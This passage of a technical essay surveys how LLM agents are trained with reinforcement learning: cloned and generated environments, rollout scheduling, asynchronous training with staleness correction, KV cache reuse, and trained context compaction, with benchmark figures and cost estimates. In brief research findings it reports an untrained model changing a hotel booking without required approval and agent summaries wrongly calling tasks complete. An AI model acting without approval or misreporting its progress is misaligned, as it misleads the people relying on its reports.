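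One option is to clone real websites, and coding agents can now do much of that work. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses a coding agent to rebuild sites from screenshots. The copies keep the functions that the tasks need, though they aren't identical to the originals. *Weblica* (2026) generates about 2,800 invented websites, which respond in 50–150 milliseconds. At $20,000 each, that many sites would cost $56 million. However, Weblica's sites have no server behind them, so they are much simpler than a full copy of a shop or booking system.

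Cheap clones of websites can be useless for training. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many people generate buggy websites from which an agent learns nothing. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) supports this concern. When the experimenters removed checks that a task was possible and that the site recorded its state correctly, both the environments and the agent's learning got worse.

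Agents can also generate the tasks. In the pipeline that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, one agent checks whether a public code project can run in a container, then designs a task with tests. A second agent builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and loopholes in the results, and a repair agent fixes them. For office work, DeepSeek builds tools that copy the interfaces of real business software. Because it used a standard training method, the company attributes essentially all its gains from post-training (the stages after pre-training) to better tasks and environments, though this is its own judgement.

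Generating 64,000 tasks would cost about $244,000 if each took ten agent runs, at the example's cost of $0.38 to produce a rollout. That is nearly as much as the training itself, but it works out to less than $4 per task, far below the price of a task written by an expert.

A third option is to replace the environment with a world model, which is trained to predict how the environment would respond to an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists the gap between simulation and reality among the biggest practical obstacles. One method it describes trains the whole system in simulation, then uses a small amount of real data to correct only the part that predicts what happens next.

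The essay accepts that better coding agents will probably solve the problem for computer use. Its stronger objection is that cheaper clones don't help with work such as building a company or winning a court case, where the outcome can take years and nobody can replay the same situation a thousand times. Training in simulated environments would help only if the skills carried over to situations the agent could never practise, which the essay calls an open question.

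### From simulation to the real system

Two recent experiments give partial evidence on whether such skills carry over. In *ThinkingBox* (2026), Kundu and Milletari of Microsoft trained a 27-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks with a simulated user. The reward depended on the records the agent left behind. After 50 training steps, the model passed 107 of 507 separate test tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38 before training. In one task, the original model changed a hotel booking without the required approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did. The trained model behaved more consistently on tasks it had not seen, but these were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how it would do with real customers.

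*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a model trained in simulation on a real robot. The model had already trained in one robot simulator and then practised two more tasks in another. Its success rate in the second simulator rose from 39.9% to 71.2% at picking up objects and from 17.0% to 78.8% at aligning blocks. It then succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained on, using between 23,000 and 132,000 tokens of context in the successful trials. The base model succeeded in none, and the model from before the final stage of training succeeded in 7.

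Much of the skill carried over without any training on a real robot. But with only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so the size of the drop in performance is uncertain. The trials repeated the two tasks from the simulator, so they tested the move to real hardware, not new skills. A team that trains agents on cloned websites could run a similar test with a few dozen attempts on the real site, if the owner allows it.

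## Keeping processors busy while agents act

A synchronous trainer waits for every rollout in a batch before it updates the weights, so the slowest rollout determines when the update can start. Suppose each of the example run's 512 rollouts has its own slot, which is space in GPU memory for its cache. If the rollouts take 12 minutes on average and the slowest takes 60, the slots are busy only a fifth of the time. That would cut rollout utilisation from the estimate's 5% to 1% and raise the cost of the run from $293,000 to about $1.07 million.

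Real batches can be even more uneven. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses at the 99th percentile are more than ten times as long as the median. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a batch of reasoning problems in which the average group of GPUs sat idle 37% of the time. Agents add further delays when a tool hangs or a network connection is slow.

Using fewer slots wastes less. If each free slot immediately takes the next rollout from a queue, then $Q$ rollouts with average time $\mu$ and maximum time $L$ finish on $K$ slots within

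$$T \le \frac{Q\mu}{K} + L$$

as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash. With 128 slots instead of 512, the example batch takes at most 48 + 60 = 108 minutes, and the slots are busy at least 44% of the time. The team pays for less idle time but may wait longer for each update.

### Running each environment independently

In a simple trainer, all agents must wait at every turn for the slowest tool call to return before any of them can continue. ROLL Flash lets each agent continue as soon as its own result arrives, so the GPU generates actions for some agents while others wait for their tools.

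The gain is larger when tool times vary more. In simulations with an average delay of 10 seconds, steps became 1.16 times as fast when the standard deviation was 1 second and 2.46 times as fast when it was 10 seconds. In real environments, Lu and colleagues cut training time from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on software tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The trainer still uses every rollout, so the change doesn't affect what the model learns from.

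Rollouts of the same task also need to be spread across workers. Some trainers generate all of a task's rollouts on one worker, so a hard task ties up that worker while others sit idle. With 64 prompts and 16 responses to each, spreading the responses across workers cut generation time from 149 to 81 seconds.

### Drafting tokens and checking them

Speculative decoding generates several tokens from one read of the cache, whereas ordinary decoding reads the whole cache for every token. A predictor that needs little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The acceptance rule preserves the model's probabilities, so the rollouts are statistically the same as with ordinary decoding.

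If the model accepts each drafted token with probability $a$, a draft of $\gamma$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1-a^{\gamma+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens per pass. With $a = 0.6$ and four drafted tokens, that is 2.3. The method suits long contexts. At an average context of 65,536 tokens, the example model needs 4.8 milliseconds per rollout to read the cache, while the arithmetic for five tokens takes just under 1 millisecond. With short contexts and a full batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and checking drafts can slow the run down.

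In reinforcement learning, the model changes at every update, so a separately trained predictor soon goes out of date. Seer, a system from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, instead predicts the next few tokens from the other rollouts in the group. Rollouts for the same task repeat many phrases, so those tokens often already appear in another rollout. In a simulation, a pass yielded 1.70 tokens on average when the predictor searched only the rollout's own text, and 2.53 when it also searched 15 others.

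Seer also runs rollouts in a better order. One rollout per group serves as a probe, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths. The scheduler then gives priority to the groups it expects to be longest. It also cuts rollouts into chunks, which can move to whichever machine has free memory. The table shows rollout speed relative to the baseline as Qin and colleagues added each part:

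| Addition | Moonlight | Qwen2-VL-72B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable chunks | 1.41× | 1.42× | 1.16× |
| Longest groups first | 1.47× | 1.56× | 1.27× |
| Drafting from the group | 1.90× | 2.04× | 1.53× |

The reported 44–104% increase in throughput covers rollouts only. Rollouts took 63% of each training step for Qwen2-VL-72B, so the whole step would be about 1.5 times as fast. The experiments trained all three models on reasoning problems, not tool use. Coding agents in a group read the same files and run similar commands, so drafting should work for them too, although it can't shorten a slow test run.

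### Starting spare rollouts

A trainer can start more rollouts than it needs and stop once enough have finished. In the real environments, ROLL Flash started 153 rollouts to collect 128, which cut synchronous training time by another 7–8%. ROLL Flash also found that adding spare groups helped more than adding rollouts to each group.

The trainer throws away the slowest rollouts. This is harmless when a rollout is slow because its sandbox crashed, but some are slow because their tasks need many turns. Hu and colleagues object that dropping these also distorts the group average in GRPO. For example, if long attempts pass more often than short ones, dropping them lowers the average and makes a short success look better than it was.

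### Pausing and resuming long rollouts

Partial rollouts keep the long attempts by pausing them when enough other rollouts have finished. The trainer then updates the weights, and the new model continues the paused rollouts in the next step. The cache no longer matches the weights, so the model has to prefill the whole context again. For the example model, one such prefill at 65,536 tokens takes a third as much compute as generating the full 131,072-token rollout. The finished trajectory also mixes text from different versions of the model.

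Long rollouts still reach the trainer late. Qin and colleagues tested a version that started twice as many rollouts as it needed. That version produced a much smaller share of long outputs than synchronous training. Seer's throughput was 43% higher, partly because the extra rollouts in the tested version overfilled the cache memory.

Restarting rollouts from scratch creates a stronger bias. On a shared cluster, another job may take the GPUs mid-rollout. Suppose this happens at random, every 30 minutes on average, and an agent is equally likely to choose a 10-minute or a 60-minute approach. A 10-minute attempt finishes without interruption 72% of the time, and a 60-minute one only 14%. If the trainer restarts every interrupted attempt from scratch, 84% of the finished attempts are short. The model then gets far more practice with the short approach, even if the long one works better.

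DeepSeek-V4's training system avoids this by logging each token as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout can continue from where it stopped. If the cache is gone, a prefill over the logged tokens rebuilds it. The agent's sandbox also has to survive the interruption.

### Training on stale rollouts

An asynchronous trainer updates the model without waiting for the slowest rollout. Usually, one set of GPUs produces rollouts continuously while another updates the weights from the finished ones, so some of the training data comes from an older version of the model. ROLL Flash limits this staleness to $\alpha$ updates, counted from the version that started the rollout. With 512 slots, the wait for the slowest rollout is spread over $\alpha+1$ batches, so the example's rollout time per batch is at most $12 + 60/(\alpha+1)$ minutes, or 32 minutes for $\alpha = 2$.

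A little staleness is usually enough. On mathematics problems, with 24 GPUs for training and 16 for rollouts, a limit of one update raised throughput by 28% and a limit of two raised it by 64%. Higher limits gave no further gain. For agents, Lu and colleagues measured these total training times:

| Method | Software tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, agents in step | 10.22 h | 13.37 h |
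| Synchronous, independent environments | 8.32 h | 8.44 h |
| The same with spare rollouts | 7.66 h | 7.85 h |
| Asynchronous, independent environments | 6.09 h | 5.87 h |
| The same with spare rollouts | 5.65 h | 4.91 h |

DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, runs several versions of the model at once. A long rollout continues under the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest weights. As an older version's rollouts finish, a scheduler moves the remaining ones onto fewer machines and loads the latest weights onto the machines this frees. The rollouts' caches can move with them because each rollout keeps the same model version. The trainer drops no rollouts, and no trajectory mixes versions.

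The reported speedups for DORA measure different things. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the time in each step when only rollouts ran fell from 14.9 to 1.8 minutes, an 8.2-fold reduction, but the whole step became only 1.56 times as fast. On 128 GPUs, total throughput was 2.12 times that of synchronous training but only 1.11 times that of partial rollouts. In production, with 4,096 processors and a model of about 500 billion parameters, rollouts for agent tasks became up to 6.2 times as fast. Hu and colleagues report that production training as a whole became 2–4 times as fast.

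Rollouts and updates can also take turns on the same GPUs. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter research agent, describes a system that stores finished trajectories in a database. When an update is due, the system pauses generation, hands the GPU memory to the trainer, then loads the new weights and resumes. By the developers' own measurement, average GPU utilisation was 93.2%, compared with 45.2% for the widely used trainer veRL. Utilisation here probably means the share of time the GPUs were active, since decoding long contexts can't get near 93% of peak arithmetic speed. The report gives no corresponding comparison of training time or agent quality.

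PEARL keeps separate GPUs for training but lends them to rollouts when they are idle. In its developers' tests, rollouts took 4.5–5.7 times as long as updates, so the training GPUs often had nothing to do. If $R$ of $B$ rollouts remain, PEARL lends the GPUs only when

$$\frac{R}{B}\,(T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}) > T_{\text{switch}}$$

where the first two times are for a full batch without and with the borrowed GPUs. If half the rollouts remain and borrowing would cut a full batch from 20 minutes to 12, it saves about four minutes, and switching has to take less than that.

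Zhu and colleagues report that PEARL achieved 2.17–2.79 times the throughput of ROLL, but PEARL had up to 12 more GPUs in that comparison. PEARL's throughput was 5.8–36.3% higher than that of a system with the same GPUs available.

### Correcting for staleness

Suppose an older version of the model began 80% of its rollouts by opening a file and 20% by running the tests, while the current version does each half the time. Among 100 stale rollouts, 80 begin by opening a file, whereas the current version would average 50. The importance ratio ($\rho$ in GRPO's formula) corrects for this difference by dividing the current probability by the old one. File openings get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and test runs get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each kind counts as 50 rollouts.

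Without the correction, the trainer would treat the old version's behaviour as that of the current model. It would keep correcting mistakes the model no longer makes and give too little weight to new ones. Lu and colleagues warn that the resulting bias can destabilise training and severely damage performance.

But the ratio can also become very large. If a token's probability was 0.1% and is now 10%, its ratio is 100, and that token could dominate the update. Trainers therefore put a cap $C$ on it:

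$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}},\ C\right)\hat{A}\;\nabla \log \pi_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the token's probability, $\hat{A}$ is the rollout's advantage, and $\nabla \log \pi_{\text{now}}$ is the direction that makes the token more likely. With a cap of 5, the token counts five times instead of 100. The cap makes training more stable but brings back some bias. Plain GRPO uses its clip instead of this cap.

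GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token, which corrects only approximately but is much more stable and easier to control than multiplying the ratios over a whole rollout. Over the 22,000 tokens that the 64-turn agent writes, a 0.1% difference in the same direction on every token would compound to a factor of about 3.5 billion.

The trainer also needs the exact probability each token had when the model generated it. Lu and colleagues therefore sample from the model's unmodified probabilities, without the usual settings that favour likely tokens or exclude unlikely ones.

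Moderate staleness seems to do little harm. In Lu and colleagues' tests on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, staleness limits of two and eight gave similar accuracy to synchronous training, even with plain GRPO. Over 100 updates with DORA, rewards also stayed close to the synchronous baseline, but the model learned somewhat more slowly when the system allowed more staleness. Slower learning reduces the time saved, so if each step is 1.56 times as fast but training needs 20% more steps, the whole run is only 1.3 times as fast.

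### The case for staying synchronous

Qin and colleagues argue that the drawbacks of asynchronous training outweigh its benefits. Stale data can lower the final quality of the model, and short rollouts fill the early batches because they finish first. Errors are also harder to reproduce when a batch depends on which rollouts finished in time. Seer shows that a team can remove much of the idle processor time without accepting these problems.

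The short-rollout problem is real. *AgentCPM-Explore* warns that easy successes reach the trainer sooner and may teach the model overly simple patterns, so its trainer leaves out successes below a minimum length. The objection about stale data is weaker, because even synchronous training has a mismatch between generation and training. Lu and colleagues point out that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, and they apply the capped ratio to that difference too.

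For agents, the choice between synchronous and asynchronous training probably depends on the tools. Seer can speed up the generation of long text, but not a 20-minute test suite. An asynchronous trainer with a staleness limit of one or two is therefore the better default when tool times vary widely. A short synchronous run is still worth doing for comparison, because it shows whether staleness is hurting the agent.

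### Reusing the cache between turns

Seer keeps the caches of waiting rollouts in a pool of ordinary memory and solid-state drives that all machines can reach, so any of them can continue a rollout. Moving a full 32 GB cache for the example model takes at least a third of a second over an 800-gigabit network, the kind Zhu and colleagues used. Recomputing it takes about 83 seconds of GPU time at 30% utilisation.

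Even when a cache is still in memory, it can be reused only up to the first token that changes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training framework from Microsoft, traces such changes to harnesses exchanging text instead of tokens. The model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but when the harness sends the conversation back, the software may split the word into "hav" and "ing". The text is identical, but the cache matches only up to that word. Removing old reasoning or tidying up a tool call also changes the tokens and limits how much of the cache can be reused.

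The change also makes updates take more compute, because the trainer can no longer join the turns into one sequence. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of rollouts stayed as one sequence, and the average rollout was split into 2.4 training samples. Summaries and helper agents caused some of these splits. Replacing the changed tokens with the originals would rejoin the turns, but the model would train on a prompt it never received. Agent Lightning joins turns only when the tokens match exactly.

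Splitting a rollout can also distort the average reward. Suppose a successful rollout with reward 1 is split into three samples, while a failed one with reward 0 stays whole. The average reward is 3/4 if the trainer counts samples, but 1/2 if it counts rollouts. He et al. recommend counting rollouts, because the way a rollout happens to be tokenised shouldn't change what the model learns.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

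When a tool result arrives, the model has to prefill it, which slows other rollouts that are decoding on the same GPU. Running prefill and decoding on separate machines prevents this interference, but the system then has to send the cache from one machine to the other.

Zhu and colleagues compared running prefill and decode on the same GPUs with running them on separate ones, using 16 GPUs in total. Separating them was 9.7% faster with 32 rollouts and 1.4% faster with 80, but 6.1% slower with 96. The best split also changed, from equal numbers of prefill and decode workers at 48 rollouts to five prefill and three decode workers at 64. Because the gains are so small, a team should start with both phases on the same GPUs and separate them only if a test on its own tasks shows a benefit.

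### Low-precision rollouts

Storing each weight and cache value in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the GPU has to read. For the example model at its average context, reading the cache would take 2.4 milliseconds per token instead of 4.8, and each machine could hold about twice as many rollouts. If this halved the GPU-hours for rollouts, the whole run would cost a third less.

The trainer usually still works in 16 bits, so it assigns slightly different probabilities to tokens than the low-precision model that generated them. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also send a token to a different expert. The capped importance ratio can correct for much of this mismatch, but only if its denominator is the probability that the low-precision model assigned when it generated the token. If the trainer recalculates that probability with its own 16-bit weights, the ratio no longer includes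 the mismatch and can't correct for it.

### How to recognise each fault

Most of these faults show up in measurements that a trainer can log at little cost.

| What the operator sees | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| GPU activity fades towards the end of every step | The batch is waiting for a few slow rollouts | Draft tokens, or allow one update of staleness |
| GPU activity drops at every turn while tools run | Agents are moving in step | Run environments independently |
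| Training GPUs are idle while rollout GPUs are full | The division of GPUs is wrong | Move or lend GPUs to rollouts |
| Finished rollouts are much shorter than those started | The system drops or restarts long attempts | Save and resume them |
| The model prefills far more tokens than each turn adds | The system loses the cache, or tokens change between turns | Compare the tokens sent with those first generated |
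| Decoding slows whenever tool results arrive | Prefill is interrupting decode | Test separate machines |
| Drafting makes full batches slower | The model rejects too many drafted tokens | Draft fewer tokens when the batch is full |
| More ratios hit the cap as rollouts get older | The data is too stale | Lower the staleness limit |
| Ratios differ from 1 even for fresh rollouts | Generation and training software disagree | Repeat the test with 16-bit rollouts |

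An operator can tell the last two faults apart by scoring a few hundred fresh rollouts with the trainer before updating the weights. The rollouts and the scores then come from identical weights, so any difference in probability comes from the software or the precision. Average reward is a poor early warning for either fault because it also changes with the difficulty of the tasks in each batch.

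## Training agents to shorten their own context

A team can also shorten the agent's context, which better scheduling and faster decoding don't do. The team gives the agent a short context window and trains it to stay within that limit by deleting old text or compacting it, usually into a summary.

### One long context or ten short ones

Suppose a task takes 327,680 tokens of reading and writing. The example model could keep them all in one context or spread them over ten contexts of 32,768 tokens each:

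| | One context of 327,680 | Ten contexts of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP for weights | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training FLOP for attention | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Largest KV cache | 81 GB | 8 GB |
| Rollouts that fit on eight H100s | 7 | 72 |
| Cost of the example run | $1.48 million | $357,000 |

The last row keeps the other assumptions of the example run. Attention takes a tenth of the compute with short contexts, but the compute for the weights stays the same, so the total falls by a factor of 4.1. The run would cost $357,000, only a fifth more than the original example, whose rollouts had 131,072 tokens each.

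In practice, the agent needs more than ten contexts, because each one after the first starts with the instructions and a summary. If these take up 6,000 tokens, the agent needs about 12 contexts, and compute falls by a factor of 3.4.

The saving also depends on the attention method. With MiniMax's sparse attention, the long context would take only 1.3 times as much compute as the ten short ones, though it would still need ten times the cache memory.

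### Four ways to shorten a context

The simplest method is to delete old tool output. The harness replaces tool results older than, say, ten turns with a short placeholder. In the average 40-turn bug fix, this would cut the final context from 48,400 tokens to about 26,000. The context still grows, because the harness keeps everything the agent wrote.

To keep the context below a fixed limit, the model can write a summary whenever the window is nearly full, then continue from the original instructions and that summary. In CompactionRL, a training method from Tsinghua University, this happens when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, and the agent normally also keeps its last two turns word for word. *ECHO* (2026) builds the new context from selected earlier turns instead of a single summary, keeping the latest three turns and up to eight older ones.

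In context folding, the agent itself decides when to shorten its context. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) gives an agent two extra tools. The "branch" tool starts a subtask, such as finding where a project defines a function. The "return" tool ends the subtask with a short message about the result, and the harness removes the steps in between from the context. If the search took 15 turns and 16,000 tokens, the main context might grow by only 200 tokens.

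External memory stores the full text outside the context. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) presents GrepMem, which combines summaries with a plain-text log of everything the agent has read and written. After the first compaction, the agent can search this log for a word or pattern, such as a file name. MemGPT, an older design, gives the agent a notepad and an archive to manage, and lets it search past messages.

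### How a summary earns its reward

There is no single correct summary, so these trainers score each one by whether the agent goes on to solve the task. Suppose an agent compacts its context twice during a rollout. The trainer splits the rollout into three stretches of work and the two summaries between them, and each of these five pieces becomes a separate training sequence that starts from the context the model had at that point. If the final tests pass, all five pieces share the reward. A summary that omits an important file path makes failure more likely, so over many rollouts the model learns to include such details.

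This works because the log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. The direction of the weight update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat{A} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(\sigma_k \mid c_k)\Big]$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the text the model wrote in piece $k$, $c_k$ is the context it had, and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the rollout. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, use a formulation of this kind to train tool use and summaries together with standard software. Their method, SUPO, compares each rollout's reward with its group, as GRPO does, and gives every piece the same advantage.

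*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses PPO and its critic, with one rollout per task. Training then doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in a group. Compaction makes that wait longer because some rollouts compact more often than others. The method also corrects two distortions caused by splitting the rollout.

CompactionRL averages the loss over tokens rather than pieces, so that tokens in short pieces don't count more than tokens in long ones. If every piece counted equally, each token in a 1,000-token summary would get 15 times the weight of a token in a 15,000-token stretch of work.

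The other distortion concerns time. PPO normally gives less credit to tokens far from the final reward. If the trainer handles each piece separately and puts the reward at its end, early pieces seem closer to success than they were. CompactionRL scales their advantages down:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

Here $A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ calculated within piece $s$ alone, $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount slightly below 1. For a 30,000-token response, the paper's settings give a discount of $1 - 1/45{,}000$, so a piece followed by 20,000 more tokens would keep 64% of its local advantage.

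Both corrections raised the score on SWE-bench Verified. The full method scored 66.4%, compared with 63.0% without the time correction and 60.0% without the length correction. The 60.0% is about the same as the model's score before reinforcement learning.

### Context folding against a long window

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter open-weight model, on two kinds of task. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that require searching a fixed collection of web documents, and the team used 150 of them for testing. For programming, they tested on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The folding agent had a window of 32,768 tokens and could open up to ten branches. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after reinforcement learning:

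| Agent | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 32,768 | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Full context | 327,680 | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32,768 | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding, plain GRPO | 32,768 | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, GRPO with penalties | 32,768 | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

Before training, the agent with the long window did clearly better than agents that used summaries or folding. After training, the folding agent did about as well as the long-window agent, using a tenth of the window. It finished ahead by three tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified and by 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus, but both leads could be due to chance, so they don't show that folding is better.

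The penalties taught the agent to use its branches properly. With plain GRPO, it often did long searches in the main context or kept working in a branch after finishing the subtask. The modified version, FoldGRPO, subtracts 1 from the reward for tokens in the main context once that context is more than half full, except in turns that open a branch. It also subtracts 0.2 for tokens in a branch that strays from its subtask and 1 for tokens in a failed tool call. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, the later conference version, calls the algorithm FoldPO.

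The formula limits each token's reward to between 0 and 1, so the penalties have no effect in failed rollouts. In a group where half the rollouts pass, a token in a successful rollout normally has an advantage of +1. A full penalty changes it to −1, the same as for a token in a failed rollout. On the coding tasks, 61% of attempts finished within the limit with plain GRPO, and 96% did with the penalties. The main context shrank from 48,900 tokens to 8,900.

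The trained folding agent made 96.5 tool calls per coding task, compared with 55.4 for the long-window agent. If the folding agent's token count rose in the same proportion, the 4.1-fold saving in compute would shrink to about 2.4-fold. Sun and colleagues found that training steps took longer with the long window, but their rollout times for the folding agent cover only the main thread, so the comparison doesn't measure the overall saving.

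### Summaries that improve with training

Lu, Sun and colleagues report that SUPO significantly improved success rates without a longer working context. On search tasks, the agent improved further when it could write more summaries during testing than during training. Later papers by other teams report more mixed results for the method.

One comes from the CompactionRL experiments. Li, Hou and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions per rollout. They tested it on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

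| Training | Testing | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 80,000, with compaction | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without compaction, 80,000 | 80,000, with compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| RL without compaction, 160,000 | 160,000, no compaction | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| SUPO, 80,000 | 80,000, with compaction | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL, summaries not trained | 80,000, with compaction | 64.5% | 21.7% |
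| CompactionRL | 80,000, with compaction | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training agents to summarize their own context added 1.9 points on one test and 4.5 on the other. After ordinary training, turning on compaction lowered the SWE-bench score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 52.5% to 48.2%. An agent that will use compaction should therefore be trained with it.

The comparison with the 160,000-token window is less conclusive. With three compactions, CompactionRL could use up to 320,000 tokens in total, twice as many as the long-window agent. When both were tested without compaction in a 160,000-token window, CompactionRL fell behind the long-window agent on SWE-bench Verified (61.8% against 64.0%) but stayed ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (24.2% against 22.1%).

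The CompactionRL run took 1,472 GPU-hours on H800s, or about $4,000 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. SUPO took 1,600 GPU-hours. Li, Hou and colleagues' experiment shows that trained compaction can match a longer window, but they don't report GPU-hours for the 160,000-token run, so we can't calculate how much money compaction saved.

### Deletion can work as well as summaries

For coding agents that haven't trained with either method, deletion performs about as well as summaries. *The Complexity Trap* compares the two on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks at $0.61 per task with deletion, 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries, and 53.4% at $1.29 with its full context. Part of the reason is that summaries seem to make an agent run for longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempts averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with deletion.

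In a smaller test on 50 tasks, combining deletion with summaries worked best. The harness deleted old tool output first and wrote its first summary only after 53 turns, which cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Either method can still reduce the number of tasks a model solves. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 40.4% of tasks with its full context, 36.4% with deletion and 31.4% with summaries.

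Yang, Shi and Zhao extended the comparison to trained agents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with five methods, using the same tasks and a 32,768-token window. The training took about 6,000 H100-hours in total, or about $16,000 at $2.74. Keeping the full context failed almost completely on long research tasks, because the agent ran out of space. The other four methods gave these results, with accuracy after training unless the table shows two values:

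| Method | Research questions, before → after RL | Questions about agent records | Exact values | Log entries | Tokens per research task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 18.6% → 34.8% | 44.9% | 20.7% | 6.6% | 0.95 million |
| Summaries (SUPO) | 45.2% → 38.1% | 45.2% | 13.9% | 6.6% | 1.15 million |
| MemGPT-style memory | 34.4% → 39.9% | 45.4% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 1.97 million |
| GrepMem | 40.9% → 46.9% | 46.1% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 1.22 million |

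Deletion and summaries again scored about the same, averaging 30.3% and 29.8% over all five tests. GrepMem was far better at finding exact values and log entries, two tasks where the agent saw the questions only after reading the text, but it used 19% more tokens than SUPO on them. For questions about agent records, which are often about causes and changes, the log made little difference and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens.

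GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over SUPO on research questions is less certain. SUPO got worse with training, and trained GrepMem scored only 1.7 points higher than SUPO did before training. Scores also moved by several points from one saved version of the model to the next, and using SUPO's score from one evaluation earlier, 42.9%, would halve the lead.

Deletion can also shorten contexts during training only. RC3, a method for research agents from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), splits each long rollout into chunks and starts each new chunk with the question, the first plan and the last few turns of reasoning, without any tool output. The finished agent uses its full context. The developers report nearly the same results as training at 128,000 tokens, in about half the time. This is attractive for a team that can't afford to train a long-window agent at full length, but the evidence comes from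 the developers' own blog post.

### Lost details, old errors and rebuilt caches

An agent loses any detail that a summary leaves out, unless it can look the detail up again. Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. On the research questions, SUPO and GrepMem compacted 25 to 27 times per task on average. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular date, the date would survive 26 summaries only 26% of the time.

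A wrong summary can do more damage than an incomplete one, because the agent treats it as fact. In one attempt that Li, Hou and colleagues examined, a summary described an old database failure as current, although a later test run had succeeded. The agent kept working on a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. Other summaries presented temporary debugging changes as the final solution, or listed the task as complete because the tests passed, even though the code still broke an explicit requirement.

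The quality of the summaries can matter a lot. When Li, Hou and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved ranged from 49.0% with the weakest summariser to 55.5% with the strongest. A well-trained summariser may therefore beat deletion, but they didn't include deletion in their comparison.

Compaction also invalidates most of the KV cache, because the cache is valid only up to the first changed token. After each summary, the model has to prefill the new context almost from the beginning. If this takes 6,000 tokens each time, 11 compactions add 66,000 tokens of prefill. Folding avoids most of this work, since the software can reuse the cache from before the branch and prefill only the returned message.

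Deleting old tool results can waste computation. If the harness removes one at every turn, everything after it changes position, so the model can't reuse its cache for that text and has to process it again. In the average bug fix with a ten-turn limit, that would be about 11,000 tokens at each turn. Yang, Shi and Zhao instead wait until the context reaches its limit and then delete enough old results to halve it. The cache stays usable between deletions.

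### When to keep the long window

Short windows save little on short tasks. Splitting the average 48,400-token bug fix into two equal halves for training would cut the example model's compute by 22%. If the second half had to start with an extra 6,000 tokens of instructions and summary, the saving would be only 9%. Short windows also save less on long tasks when the base model uses sparse or compressed attention, as the 1.3-fold difference with MiniMax's method shows.

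A long window is also the safer choice when the team can't train the agent to manage its context. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untrained long-window agent beat both untrained alternatives by about six to nine percentage points. A weak base model may not benefit from such training yet. In a case study with a 4-billion-parameter model, *ACM* (2026) reports that context management has measurable effects only when the agent can sustain long attempts.

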